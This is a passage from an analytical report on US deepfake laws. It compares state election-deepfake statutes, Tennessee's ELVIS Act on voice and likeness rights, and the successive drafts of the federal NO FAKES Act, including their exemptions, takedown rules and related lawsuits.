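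Legislators talked more about voters' access to true information than about election security or candidates' reputations. Berman said "voters have a right to know" when someone has manipulated a recording. John Crane, an Indiana senator, wanted a system that would give voters the best information without trying to control everything.

The laws mostly protect candidates, a conclusion Goldberg reached partly by comparing who may sue. Florida, Texas and Wisconsin rely on criminal penalties, and the other seven states let candidates sue. Washington and Indiana let only candidates sue. Minnesota also lets the person depicted, the attorney general, and city and county attorneys sue, and Utah lets ordinary citizens sue. Michigan is the only one of the ten that lets organizations sue, so only its deepfake law would have given the League of Women Voters a case against someone like Kramer.

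State laws also differ in when they apply. Michigan's covers the 90 days before an election, California's the 60 days before and Texas's the 30 days before. Minnesota's applies for 90 days before a nominating convention and again once ballots have gone out. In *To Craft Effective State Laws on Deepfakes and Elections, Mind the Details* (2025), Goldberg links the limits to the idea that voters pay attention mainly in the last weeks of a campaign. Goldberg recommends 60 days, which leaves time to sue and relies on the press to correct earlier fakes. A shorter period also makes a law easier to defend against a free-speech challenge.

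All four states with time limits held their hearings before the robocall. Florida, Idaho, Indiana, Utah and Wisconsin finished theirs afterward, and by Goldberg's count none of them set a limit. If legislators had based time limits on the robocall, which came two days before a vote, short limits should have become more common.

The intent rules also focus on candidates. Florida's law mentions intent to injure a candidate, and Michigan's mentions harm to a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects, though it also requires intent to change how people vote. Minnesota's law requires intent to influence the result, which would include persuading people to stay home. Texas requires proof that the person had the intent both when making the video and when sharing it.

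Goldberg thinks these rules could keep plaintiffs from getting the laws' main civil remedy, a court order that quickly stops a fake from spreading. Plaintiffs have to ask for the order almost as soon as they sue, before the two sides have exchanged the evidence that might prove intent. Kramer had admitted on television what he did, but the League waited three months for a hearing on its request for an early order, and a 90-day limit could have run out by then.

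The rules on who may sue do not reliably show a law's purpose, because a candidate has the strongest reason to act fast and also protects voters by getting a fake taken down. One researcher's grouping of short discussions is also open to dispute. The intent rules are better evidence of purpose, because they can exclude a fake that deceives voters without hurting any candidate.

### Legislators as possible victims

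Legislators run for office, so election deepfakes could target them, and several said so. Alex Rizo, a Florida representative, told his committee that "all of us are susceptible". Ilana Rubel, who leads the Democrats in Idaho's House, told colleagues that it could happen to anyone on the committee. She had made a deepfake of a colleague but did not share it. Her cosponsor had been the target of manipulated media in his last race.

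The cosponsor's experience was also a vivid case, though few people outside Idaho would have heard of it. The legislators deciding on the bill knew the victim, and the experience may have done more than the robocall to focus the bill on candidates. Idaho's hearings were in March 2024, six weeks after the robocall, and in the remarks Goldberg quotes, Rubel talked about whether a candidate had really said something.

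The Brennan Center's complaint that legislators concentrated on deepfakes of themselves therefore has some support, but legislators may also have been filling a gap in the law. Committee members in several states asked why candidates couldn't simply sue for defamation, and sponsors answered that public figures have to prove too much. If so, candidates needed a new law more than voters did, since laws on intimidation and robocalls already protected voters. Goldberg's study supports this view, finding that the older laws dealt mainly with voting rights and barely touched candidates' reputations. Self-interest and a real gap in the law would both lead to statutes about candidates, and the hearings do not show which mattered more.

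The robocall cannot explain most of the testimony, because 17 of the 25 hearings came before it, including every hearing in California, Michigan, Minnesota, Texas and Washington.

### Little on keeping people from voting

From January through July 2024, 14 states passed new rules on deepfakes in political communications, according to the Brennan Center. It found "remarkably little" new policy on the use of AI to attack election security or suppress votes, or on how officials use AI to run elections. The robocall, which had been national news for six months, was an attempt to suppress votes, so laws modeled closely on it should have addressed vote suppression.

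Legislators may have thought older laws were enough, and in some states they had reason to. In 2020 Jacob Wohl and Jack Burkman sent about 85,000 robocalls, largely to cities with many Black residents. The calls claimed that police and debt collectors would use the details of people who voted by mail. A federal judge ordered the men to call everyone back with a correction, and the case later settled. In June 2024 Michigan's highest court ruled that the state's law against interfering with voters covers deliberate lies about voting requirements or procedures that are meant to deter or influence voters. Goldberg thinks the ruling would cover deepfakes that spread such lies.

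Like the Biden robocall, the Wohl calls used recorded messages to frighten or mislead people out of voting, and a court could order the callers to stop in either case. The main difference is that the Biden robocall used a cloned voice. A new law limited to AI calls would not cover the Wohl calls, so relying on a general law against lying to voters is not necessarily an oversight.

The Brennan Center's finding is also about new policy on particular subjects. A deepfake law can cover vote suppression without mentioning it. Minnesota's law probably would, because a fake that keeps one party's supporters at home influences the election result.

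### Louisiana and Maryland

Two laws from May 2026 come closer to the facts of the robocall, in different ways. Louisiana's Act 559 looks more like the robocall case: anyone who uses AI to copy a public figure's voice in a campaign call must say so clearly at the start. The state ethics board can fine violators up to $2,500 for a first violation and up to $5,000 for later ones. According to the law firm Phelps Dunbar, "public figure" includes federal elected officials, so the term would have covered a sitting president.

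But Louisiana's new law might not cover the Biden robocall. According to the Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest Act 559 (HB 639)* (2026), it applies to calls already regulated by an older section, which means calls "expressly advocating" support for or opposition to a candidate, an elected official or a ballot measure. The Biden message asked for help electing Democrats generally and mentioned Trump only to explain why people should not vote on Tuesday. A lawyer for the caller could argue that it never told anyone to support or oppose a particular candidate. New Hampshire's 2009 rule leaves much less room for this argument because it covers any information about a candidate or party.

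The older section is also why the rule covers only phone calls. Legislators added AI voices to a law on telephone campaigning, so the rule would be limited to calls whether or not they had the Biden robocall in mind.

Louisiana's separate law on campaign ads, *House Bill No. 459* (Louisiana Legislature, 2026), excludes federal candidates. Under the two laws together, a campaign call in a cloned voice of a Louisiana congresswoman needs a disclosure if it urges people to vote against her, but a fake video of her with the same message does not. The legislature probably excluded federal candidates because federal law governs their campaigns, not because of the case a sponsor had in mind.

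Maryland's law resembles the robocall less closely but fits its harm better. It applies to convincing fakes of a person in pictures, sound or video, whether the maker used AI or some other digital tool. The offender must act knowingly or recklessly, with an aim such as influencing someone's decision about voting, and must cause or intend harm to a voter or a ballot petition. The Kansas Press Association notes that the law does not define this harm. Tricking a voter into giving up her vote would be the most obvious example.

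Biden's absence from the ballot would probably not help a defendant in Maryland, since the law does not require the person depicted to be a candidate. A label saying that AI made the recording would not automatically protect the caller either.

The state's elections administrator must also publicly correct credible reports of false information about voting procedures, results or rights, and can ask a court to order its removal. The administrator cannot get such an order against a website that hosts someone else's post. This limit would not have mattered for the robocall, because phone calls leave nothing online to take down. A quick public correction is more useful against a robocall. In New Hampshire, a private citizen spent a night and a day making one.

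Maryland's law also covers more of the variants, such as the same message in a video on social media or in the cloned voice of a local election clerk. Louisiana's rule on calls would not cover the video, and the clerk might not be well known enough to count as a public figure. Maryland legislators were also considering deepfakes other than robocalls. Cheryl Kagan's *Slate of Maryland election reform bills set to go into law*, a news report on the website of one of the bill's cosponsors, mentions a faked picture of immigration agents at a polling place as a target of the law.

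Louisiana's law works better than Maryland's when a fake harms a candidate without misleading anyone about how to vote. If a campaign calls voters in the governor's cloned voice to attack a legislative candidate, Louisiana requires a disclosure. In Maryland, the call might not count as harming a voter. If a text message repeats the robocall's false claim without imitating anyone, neither state's deepfake rules apply, but Maryland's administrator would still have to correct the claim.

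### Labels and the 2026 campaign

Maryland was the 30th state with an election-deepfake law, according to Biometric Update's *Election deepfake laws spread across US ahead of 2026 midterms* (2026), and Louisiana's law on ads followed in June. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted 31 states with such laws that month. All but Maryland, Minnesota and Texas allow a deepfake of a candidate if it carries a label.

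By early September of the 2026 campaign, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found at least 164 ads made or enhanced with AI, with almost $80 million in spending behind them. About seven in ten carried no disclosure. Those ads did not necessarily break the law, because the count includes harmless uses of AI as well as deceptive imitations of real people, some ads ran in states with no disclosure law, and Louisiana exempts federal candidates. The count also doesn't measure how many voters the ads misled, and it covers only ads, so it would not include a robocall like Kramer's.

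Labels also have mixed effects on viewers. In two experiments with 7,579 Americans, described by the Kansas Press Association, warnings on misleading AI images made people less likely to believe the claims. But labels that said only that AI had made the image hardly changed people's willingness to share or otherwise engage with the posts. Other researchers found that people rated headlines as less accurate when they were labeled as AI-written, so labels can also make people doubt true information.

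Kramer's plan depended on people believing that Biden was calling, so a label would probably have ruined it. Someone in his position would therefore not add one, and a disclosure law mainly gives the state another way to punish such a caller if it can find him.

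## Tennessee's ELVIS Act

A law that follows a vivid case can still be broad. Tennessee's ELVIS Act became law on March 21, 2024, after a song faked the voices of two famous singers, but it protects every individual's voice, applies year-round and doesn't mention AI. At the time, 14 states had laws on sexual deepfakes and 10 had laws on political ones, and MultiState called the act the first state deepfake law outside those two categories. Its breadth probably comes more from an older Tennessee statute and the music industry than from the song.

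### "Heart on My Sleeve"

In April 2023 a TikTok user called Ghostwriter released "Heart on My Sleeve", which used AI to imitate the voices of Drake and The Weeknd without their consent. Copyright law was a poor fit because copyright in a recording covers the particular sounds on it, and these vocals were new. Fowler and Fowler, in *Why Tennessee’s ELVIS Act Is the King of Artificial Intelligence Protections*, say that anyone could distribute such an imitation "without any legal repercussions". This slightly overstates the gap, since in 1988 a federal appeals court ruled in favor of the singer Bette Midler after Ford imitated her voice in a commercial. But that ruling concerned California law and an advertisement, and "Heart on My Sleeve" was not an advertisement.

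*First-of-Its-Kind AI Law Addresses Deep Fakes and Voice Clones* (Bailey, Pinkins and Pratt, 2024) connects the song to the Act through the music executives who began calling for AI laws soon after the song came out. The governor's signing announcement, *PHOTOS* (Tennessee Governor's Office, 2024), refers to AI cloning services that let users make fake works in other people's voices, but does not mention the song. The song therefore probably influenced the bill indirectly, by alarming the music industry.

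### The governor, the labels and the musicians

Governor Bill Lee announced the bill on January 10, 2024, with songwriters, producers and performers in attendance (MusicRow, 2024). Senate Majority Leader Jack Johnson and House Majority Leader William Lamberth sponsored it.

Musicians also dominated the hearings. According to the Nashville Songwriters Association International (2024), the first hearing, on February 13, was before a House subcommittee, which heard from the singer and actor Chrissy Metz, the songwriter Jamie Moore and a senior vice president of the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), which represents record companies. The Christian singers Natalie Grant and Matt Maher and the songwriter David Hodges testified later that month, according to the Gospel Music Association. The same day, the Recording Academy, which runs the Grammys, brought its members to the Capitol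 to lobby.

Legislators in the election-deepfake hearings worried that deepfakes could harm them personally, while those considering the ELVIS Act heard from an industry that, by Governor Lee's figures, supports more than 61,617 jobs in Tennessee. Lee's announcement lists 20 supporting groups besides the RIAA, nearly all from the music business.

The main opposition came from film and television. Futurism quoted Ben Sheffner, a lawyer for the Motion Picture Association, telling a Nashville television station that the bill would "absolutely chill" films and shows about real people. The House nevertheless passed the bill 93 to 0 and the Senate 30 to 0.

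### A law made for Elvis Presley

The ELVIS Act amended a 1984 statute that also came out of a famous case. After Presley died in 1977, a dispute over pewter statuettes of him reached a federal appeals court, which ruled in 1980 that a celebrity's right of publicity ended at death. The legislature responded by giving every individual an inheritable property right in their name, photograph and likeness.

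The 1984 law protected ordinary people as well as stars, but it did not mention voices. In *Tennessee Legislature Sends Right of Publicity Bill to Governor's Desk*, Rothman (2024), a law professor who specializes in the right of publicity, finds this surprising in a law prompted by a singer's death. The law may have left out voices because the dispute behind it was about souvenirs, which use a singer's face and name. The omission lasted 40 years, though Rothman thinks judge-made law probably protected voices in the meantime.

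The old law was also limited to advertising, selling and fundraising. *All Shook Up* (Rodgers, 2025) gives the example of a local news anchor who sued a gossip website over an article. A federal court sided with the website because it found no link between the anchor's name and picture and any rise in the site's traffic or advertising revenue. Even if the law had covered voices, it would have been just as hard to apply to a free song posted on TikTok.

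### From the old law to the new one

The table compares the 1984 law with the bill as Lamberth introduced it (Tennessee General Assembly, *House Bill 2091*, 2024) and as Lee signed it (Tennessee General Assembly, *House Bill No. 2091*, 2024).

| Feature | 1984 law | Bill as introduced | Law as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it protects | Name, photograph, likeness | Adds voice | Same as the bill |
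| Which uses it covers | Advertising, selling, fundraising | Adds making a voice or likeness available to the public | Same as the bill |
| Tools | None | Tools mainly for producing "an individual's" photograph, voice or likeness without authorization | Tools mainly for copying a "particular, identifiable" individual, if the distributor knows there is no authorization |
| News, public affairs and sports | Exempt | Exempt only as far as the First Amendment protects them | Same as the bill |
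| Parody, criticism, films about real people, fleeting uses | No exemption | No exemption | Exempt only as far as the First Amendment protects them |
| Record companies | No special power to sue | Can sue to enforce their artists' rights | Same as the bill |

Legislators made two important changes to the bill, narrowing the rule on tools and adding most of the exemptions, although Bailey and colleagues write that it passed "without material amendment". Adams and Reese's *ELVIS Act Becomes Law; Tennessee Safeguards Against AI Deepfakes* (2024) quotes the original, wider rule on tools as if it were the law.

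The new exemption for films closely matches the studios' complaint. It lets a film portray a real person unless the film is meant to be mistaken, and is mistaken, for an authentic recording in which that person took part. Free-speech objections therefore shaped this law, although its basic prohibitions stayed in place.

### Three grounds for a lawsuit

Johnson's office told Adams and Reese that the Act creates three separate causes of action, meaning three grounds on which someone can sue.

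The first extends the 1984 rule to voices. It applies to anyone who knowingly uses a person's name, photograph, voice or likeness, without consent, to advertise or sell something or to raise money.

The second applies to anyone who publishes, performs, distributes, transmits or otherwise makes available to the public a person's voice or likeness, knowing that the person did not authorize it. The defendant need not have made money or deceived anyone, so labeling the work "AI-generated" is no defense. This is the part that fits "Heart on My Sleeve".

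The third applies to anyone who distributes software or another tool whose "primary purpose or function" is producing a particular person's photograph, voice or likeness without authorization. This would cover a voice model built only to sing like Drake, but probably not a general music generator, because no single person's voice is its main product. The bill as introduced would have put the makers of any service used mainly for unauthorized voice cloning at risk of liability, whichever voices their customers chose.

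The act also defines "voice" broadly, as any sound that is "readily identifiable and attributable to a particular individual", whether it is the person's actual voice or a simulation. Violations are also misdemeanors, punishable by up to 11 months and 29 days in jail and a $2,500 fine.

### More liability, weaker exemptions

Rothman welcomed the protection for voices as overdue. But three days before Lee signed the bill, she wrote that its other changes "greatly expand" liability while cutting back the exemptions. The second cause of action is not limited to performances or commerce, so it could apply to news reports, documentaries and books, and to ordinary people who share recordings online. She conceded that the knowledge requirement might prevent the most extreme results.

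The list of exemptions looks longer than before, but each applies only "to the extent such use is protected by the First Amendment". The old exemption for news had no such condition. A court would have to decide the constitutional question first, and a defendant who won on it would not need the exemption. Wilson Sonsini's *The ELVIS Act*, a law firm's analysis, also warns that the condition could make fair use harder to prove. Newspapers, broadcasters and other media that carry advertisements lost some protection too. They used to be liable only if they knew that an ad used someone's identity without permission, but now they can be liable if they reasonably should have known.

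The criticism is more convincing for sound than for pictures. Rothman thought the second cause of action might extend to names and photographs, but it lists only "voice or likeness". Her markup of the statute, *Redline Elvis Act* (Rothman's Roadmap to the Right of Publicity, 2024), shows that the Act also keeps the 1984 definition of likeness as the use of a person's image "for commercial purposes". A court could therefore decide that a news photograph or a picture shared among friends is not covered. Her guide to the state's law, *Tennessee* (Rothman's Roadmap to the Right of Publicity), takes the opposite view, that commercial context no longer matters for likenesses either. The Act has no comparable limit for voices, so a reporter who airs a leaked recording of a real official, knowing the official objects, would have to rely on the First Amendment.

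Supporters mostly answered a different complaint, that the bill was only for stars. Rodgers quotes two statements from the *Tennessean*'s coverage, that the bill "protects all Tennesseans" and that it "applies to everyone". These are good answers to that complaint, but Rothman was worried about the law's breadth. The sponsors' closest reply on free speech is the list of exemptions, which she had already taken into account.

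Fowler and Fowler defend the Act more fully, calling it "a gold standard." They want Congress to copy much of it because they think a patchwork of state laws protects people only as well as the weakest of them. One of them is a senior lawyer at the performers' union SAG-AFTRA, which backed the bill, though they wrote in a personal capacity.

### Six variants of a fake song

The ELVIS Act's second cause of action covers a man who clones a country singer's voice, uses it in a new song and posts the song online, knowing she has not agreed. Each row of the table changes one feature of this example.

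| Change | Still covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The voice belongs to a woman he works with | Probably | The Act protects every individual |
| He imitates the singer himself, in a tribute show | Yes, on the wording | Performing a simulated voice counts, though the First Amendment may protect him |
| He posts a real recording of her talking | Yes, on the wording | Her actual voice counts too |
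| He copies her style, but nobody would take the voice for hers | No | The voice must be identifiable |
| He posts a fake picture of her, with no sound | Unclear | "Likeness" may mean only commercial use |
| He uses her cloned voice to phone her grandmother and ask for money | Unclear | One private call may not be "to the public" |

Rodgers discusses a worker who makes an AI recording in a colleague's voice and passes it around the workplace. The other employees would easily recognize the voice, which should satisfy the definition, but whether a workplace counts as "the public" is less certain. The bigger problem is that the victim might pay a lawyer and get little more than an order to stop. If she won, she could recover her actual losses and the defendant's profits, but an office prank earns no profits, and the Act sets no minimum award and provides legal fees only to members of the armed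 forces.

Tribute acts were the critics' favorite example. RealClearPolicy's *ELVIS Act Needs to Be 'Returned to Sender'* (2024), an opinion piece against the bill, put the number of Elvis impersonators in the United States at more than 35,000. Joseph Fishman, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, said the bill would threaten the kind of Johnny Cash tribute band that plays all over Nashville, even though "no one is being deceived". He told Radio X (2024) that the wording "sweeps in innocuous behavior". A First Amendment defense might well succeed, but the band would have to make it in court.

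The Act is a poor fit for the scam call. Its first cause of action covers soliciting donations, but asking for bail money in a relative's voice may not count as that. The right also belongs to the person whose voice the caller copied, so the grandmother could not sue under the Act for the money she lost. Her granddaughter could perhaps claim the caller's profits if he were identified. Fraud law is the more obvious remedy. The Biden robocall would be an easier case because it went to thousands of voters, but only Biden could have sued, not the voters it misled.

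Bailey and colleagues say the Act covers only Tennessee residents, so it might not apply even to the original song, since Drake and The Weeknd are both from Toronto. But the Act's definition of an individual, "human being, living or dead", contains no residency requirement.

### Broad protection, narrower use

The Act's protection of everyone dates from the 1984 law, which already contained the phrases "every individual" and "in any medium in any manner." In both Tennessee and Louisiana, the older statute determined much of the new law's scope. Tennessee's rule is general because legislators added voices to a general statute on identity, whereas Louisiana's is about campaign calls because legislators there added AI voices to a statute on those calls.

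The extension beyond advertising is new, and the song probably influenced it, because a law limited to advertising would not have covered the song. This fits Schauer and Zeckhauser's view that laws prompted by a single case tend to be too broad.

The rules on who can sue, by contrast, closely fit the recording industry. A company with an exclusive contract for someone's services "as a recording artist", or an exclusive license to distribute that person's recordings, can enforce the person's rights in court. The Act gives no such power to a film studio, a podcast network or a voice actor's agency. According to Bailey and colleagues, podcasters and voice actors can use the Act against former employers who exploit their voices, but they have to bring the case themselves. A singer's record company may be willing to sue for her. It could even sue over a fan's imitation that she was content to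 ignore, as long as she had not authorized it.

Recording artists' heirs may also keep these rights longer than most heirs, because few other families have anything like an album to sell. The rights last for ten years after death and then end if nobody uses them commercially for two years. Under the 2024 changes, having a recording on sale counts as commercial use, so a singer's heirs may keep the rights indefinitely if the albums stay available.

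### Lawsuits and attempts to amend the law

The estates of famous singers have filed two prominent lawsuits under the Act. In November 2025 the trust that controls Johnny Cash's publicity rights sued Coca-Cola in Nashville over a college football commercial, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Johnny Cash estate hits Coca-Cola with ELVIS Act lawsuit*. The trust says the company used a Cash tribute singer to imitate him. It does not allege any use of AI, according to American Songwriter, so a law limited to AI would not have helped it. Coca-Cola admits that the voice is not Cash's but denies using a "sound-alike", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Coca-Cola denies Johnny Cash ‘sound-alike’ claim, disputes infringement in estate lawsuit*. Because the Act covers simulations, the admission does not settle the case.

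The second suit is closer to the fake Drake song. On November 6, 2026, Elvis Presley Enterprises and other rights holders sued the AI music generator Suno in a federal court in California, alleging violations of the ELVIS Act and copyright infringement. They submitted nearly 50 recordings as examples, some in a voice they call "readily identifiable" as Presley's, a phrase taken from the Act (So, 2026, *Elvis Presley Enterprises claims Suno violated Tennessee’s ELVIS Act*). Suno says it blocks prompts that name specific artists and screens the files that users upload (Henderson, 2026, *Elvis Presley estate shakes up licensing, copyright lawsuit against AI music generator*).

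The rule on tools may not help the Presley plaintiffs much, since Suno produces songs in all kinds of voices. Under the bill as introduced, they would at least not have had to show that the tool was mainly for copying one particular person. They may do better under the second cause of action, if the court accepts that Suno, and not just the user who typed the prompt, makes the imitation available to the public.

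Legislators have made little progress in amending the Act. BillTrack50's *TN SB2655* (2026) records a bill to extend the initial period of rights after death from 10 years to 100, which would mainly have benefited estates. It died in April 2026. As written, a 2025 House bill would only replace "glee club" with "choral group" in one definition, but FastDemocracy's *HB 905* (2025) lists it as a caption bill, a placeholder that legislators can later fill with something more substantial. In February 2026 a committee postponed it so that the Act's supporters and opponents could look for wording acceptable to both, according to Citizen Portal's *Committee rolls House Bill 905 to special calendar for further stakeholder work* (2026), an AI-generated summary of the meeting. Congress may also leave the Act alone, since the federal NO FAKES bill would not override state laws on digital replicas that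 existed by January 2, 2025, according to Holland & Knight (2026).

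## The drafting of the NO FAKES Act

Senators began drafting a national counterpart to Tennessee's law in 2023, before Tennessee acted, and are still revising it. The NO FAKES Act would give each person a property right over digital replicas of their voice and appearance. Its sponsors published a discussion draft in October 2023 and introduced bills in 2024, 2025 and 2026. A Senate committee then rewrote parts of the 2026 bill. Every version protects everyone, not just professional performers. Later versions cover more kinds of media but no longer apply to people who make a replica and never share it.

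### A fake song and a dental advertisement

Senators Chris Coons, Marsha Blackburn, Amy Klobuchar and Thom Tillis released the discussion draft on October 12, 2023. According to The Fashion Law, a legal news site, their one-page summary gave two examples: "Heart on My Sleeve" and ads for a dental plan that used an AI-generated Tom Hanks, though Hanks had no connection with the plan. The sponsors talked mostly about performers. The full title of *Senators Coons, Blackburn, Klobuchar, Tillis announce draft of bill* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2023) lists actors, singers and performers before "individuals". Blackburn called the draft a good first step in protecting "our creative community" (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, *Blackburn, Coons, Tillis, Klobuchar Announce Draft Of Bill*, 2023).

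The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2023* (2023) gave the right to "each individual", but its definition of a digital replica closely fitted the two examples. The copy had to be "nearly indistinguishable" from the real voice or likeness, and it had to appear in a sound recording or audiovisual work in which the person had not performed or appeared. The drafters left "nearly indistinguishable" in brackets, which usually marks unsettled wording. A fake song is a sound recording and a video advertisement is an audiovisual work, but a still picture is neither, because copyright law treats an audiovisual work as a series of related images.

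The draft would therefore have missed the fake pictures of Taylor Swift that spread three months later. It would also have missed the slowed video of Nancy Pelosi, because she really did appear in the original. These gaps are some of the better evidence that a law's text can be limited to the medium of the cases behind it. But senators who set out to protect singers and actors might have written about recordings and films without either of the cases behind the draft, since performers work in those media.

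The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2024* (2024), introduced on July 31, 2024, closed the gap within ten months by adding still images and transmissions. It also covered real recordings if someone had "materially altered" the fundamental character of the performance or appearance. A copy had to be "highly realistic" and readily identifiable as the person, whereas the draft had required it to be nearly indistinguishable from the original. The Swift images may have prompted the addition of stills, but a witness could also have pointed out the omission at the Senate Judiciary Committee's April 2024 hearing on the draft.

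### The Copyright Office's case for protecting everyone

On the day the senators introduced the 2024 bill, the U.S. Copyright Office published *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 1* (2024), the results of an inquiry it had begun in August 2023. The report's opening, which Hofstra University's *Copyright and AI* reproduces, mentions AI-generated musical performances, robocalls that impersonate candidates, and pornographic videos. The Office thus considered together the three kinds of case that led legislators to separate laws on singers' voices, elections and sexual images.

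The Copyright Office recommended that Congress adopt one rule protecting "all individuals" from the knowing distribution of unauthorized digital replicas, according to its announcement, *Copyright Office Releases Part 1 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2024). The Office acknowledged that people had long been able to make fake images and recordings, but it was worried by how easily, quickly and convincingly generative AI makes them. It also found state laws inconsistent and insufficient, according to Mondaq's *US Copyright Office Recommends the Creation of a Federal Right*, and called new federal legislation "urgently needed".

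The argument for covering everyone is that software that can imitate Drake can also imitate a schoolteacher, whose rights under state law depend on where she lives. The Office considered songs, calls and pictures together and proposed a general right, which fits Sherwin's suggestion that rule-makers do better when they consider several sets of facts.

The Office wasn't the source of the bill's coverage of ordinary people, however, since the 2023 draft already protected them. It more plausibly influenced the rules on producing replicas. The draft and the 2024 bill both made people liable for producing a replica, even if they never showed it to anyone. The Office instead recommended a law against distribution, and the 2025 bill dropped liability for production. The sponsors followed the Office less closely on how long the right should last. It called for protection during a person's lifetime,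 while every version of the bill lets heirs keep the right for up to 70 years after death.

### Four texts compared

The table follows the main provisions from the draft to the committee's text of June 2026. The 2025 column comes from the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2025* (2025) and the last column from the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026).

| Provision | 2023 draft | 2024 bill | 2025 bill | 2026 committee text |
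|---|---|---|---|---|
| People protected | Everyone, living or dead | Same | Same | Same, but people who are not famous cannot sue over a purely coincidental resemblance |
| Digital replica | Nearly indistinguishable copy in a sound recording or audiovisual work | Highly realistic copy; adds still images, transmissions and altered real recordings | Same | Same |
| Making a replica without sharing it | Liable | Liable, if the maker knows there is no authorization | Not liable | Not liable |
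| Tools | No specific rule | Distributor can share liability if the tool is mainly for unauthorized replicas | Distributor liable if the tool is mainly for copying specifically identified people | Same |
| Platforms | No takedown system | Must remove material after a notice | Some must also remove later uploads that match | Same |
| User's answer to a takedown | None | Sue the person who sent the notice | Same | Send a counter-notice |
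| Licenses from living people | Lawyer and written agreement, or union contract; no time limit | Written; 10 years at most, 5 for minors | Same | Same, and an adult must sign in person |
| Rights after death | 70 years | 10 years, renewable up to 70 if the estate uses them | Same | Same, but having a recording or film on sale counts as use |
| Exceptions | News, biography, criticism, satire, parody, minor uses | Similar subjects, more conditions; none for sexually explicit fakes | Same | Adds libraries, archives and nonprofit schools |
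| Minimum damages | $5,000 per violation | Individuals $5,000 per work; platforms $5,000 per copy or display | Platforms $25,000 per work if they act in good faith, otherwise up to $750,000 | Same |
| Other state laws | All survive | Some new claims displaced | More new claims displaced | Same |

Redrafting broadened the NO FAKES Act's definition of a replica, its remedies and the range of companies that victims can sue. It also narrowed the bill's coverage of private production and general-purpose tools and, for a time, the rights of heirs. The range of people the bill protects hardly changed, although the cases its sponsors first cited involved only celebrities.

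### What victims could and could not sue over

The 2026 text would fill several of the gaps in narrower laws. A realistic fake of a colleague in a bikini, or drunk and covered in vomit, would count as a digital replica if someone shared it publicly. So would the picture of the Georgia mayor kissing a man who was not her husband. The bill does not require a picture to be sexually explicit or election-related, and labeling it "AI-generated" would be no defense.

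The bill is also more useful to an ordinary victim than the ELVIS Act. If a worker posts a recording in a colleague's cloned voice, the colleague could recover at least $5,000 without proving a loss. Since 2024, the bill has also required a losing defendant to pay the victim's legal fees, which the 2023 draft left to the court's discretion. The 2025 and 2026 versions let a victim get a subpoena from a court clerk that makes a platform identify the person behind an anonymous account. The mayor's lawyers could use this, though the clerk would issue the subpoena on a sworn declaration without deciding whether the picture broke the law.

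Someone who makes a fake nude video of a colleague without sharing it would have violated the first two versions of the bill but not the later ones. *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice* (Donaldson, 2026) and the Recording Academy both describe the 2026 bill as punishing people who make replicas, but the text covers only sharing them and supplying certain tools.

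The bill also covers scams less well than its sponsors' statements suggest. In the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* (2026), Blackburn said AI should not give scammers a free pass to exploit someone's voice. The bill would cover an ad with a fake Tom Hanks, because the ad is public. Like Tennessee's law, it probably does not cover a private scam call in a cloned voice, and only the person copied could sue. The limit on who can sue also weakens the American Medical Association's case for the bill in *Senate panel passes NO FAKES Act; AMA urges Congressional approval*. The association's chief executive worries about fakes of trusted voices that promote unproven treatments. If a fake of a doctor promoted such a treatment, the doctor could sue, but a patient who followed the advice could not.

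### Tools for copying one person or anyone

Under the 2024 bill, software distributors could share liability for someone else's replica only if their product was mainly for making unauthorized replicas, had little other commercial use, or was marketed for that purpose. The 2025 bill made distributing such software a separate violation but limited this to tools for copying "a specifically identified individual or individuals". A "nudify" app that works on any woman's photograph would therefore probably fall outside the rule.

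Tennessee's legislature had narrowed its rule on tools in much the same way a year earlier. Both changes help companies whose products can imitate anyone. The Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026) lists OpenAI and IBM among the bill's endorsers. The change gives them a good reason to endorse the bill, but that doesn't establish that they asked for the narrower rule.

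This change preceded the Grok scandal, and the 2026 bill kept it. Under the bill, a woman whose photo Grok had edited to show her in a bikini could demand that X remove the picture and could sue the user who posted it. She would have more trouble suing Grok's maker for supplying the chatbot, because the bill protects distributors of general tools from liability for the replicas that people make with them. If vivid cases controlled the bill's wording, this protection would have been an obvious provision to revise.

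### Takedowns

Section 230, a federal law, normally protects websites from lawsuits over what their users post, but not from intellectual property claims. Every version of NO FAKES uses this exception by calling the right "intellectual property", so a platform could be liable for a user's fake song.

The 2023 draft had no procedure for platforms to follow. The 2024 bill let them avoid liability by removing a replica as soon as feasible after a notice. A platform that failed to act would have owed $5,000 for each copy or display, so a clip displayed 10,000 times could in theory have cost it $50 million. The 2025 bill capped the amount at $750,000 per work and set a much lower figure for platforms that tried in good faith to comply. YouTube and TikTok now endorse the bill.

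In return, the 2025 bill would help victims keep a fake from coming back by requiring sites that mainly host user uploads to remove later copies that match a "digital fingerprint" of the original. Each site could choose its matching method, and some methods are weak. A cryptographic hash, for instance, is a code computed from a file's exact contents, so changing a single frame of a video would defeat it. Beyond this matching, platforms would have no duty to monitor what users post, as IPWatchdog's *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage* (2026) notes.

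Under the 2024 and 2025 bills, a platform could safely restore a video removed by mistake only if the user who posted it sued the complainant within 14 days. Open internet groups objected, and the 2026 bill added a counter-notice, according to *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Manatt. The 2026 bill also requires complainants to state that none of the exceptions applies, so they have to consider whether a video is news or parody before sending a notice.

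The two sides still face different burdens. The complainant can sign electronically, but the user must sign on paper in front of a notary and agree that a federal court may hear a case against him. Either can owe $25,000 for a knowing misrepresentation. The bill lets the platform choose whether to restore the material, though Donaldson writes that the platform restores it if nobody sues within 14 days. A platform that "opts to replace" what it removed must wait at least 14 days, so a satirical video taken down ten days before an election would stay down until after the vote.

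The sponsors listed three changes for 2026: the counter-notice, the exemption for libraries and research institutions, and technical fixes for streaming services. None of these came from a scandal. By this stage, the people shaping the bill's details were mostly those it would affect.

### Performers, record companies and heirs

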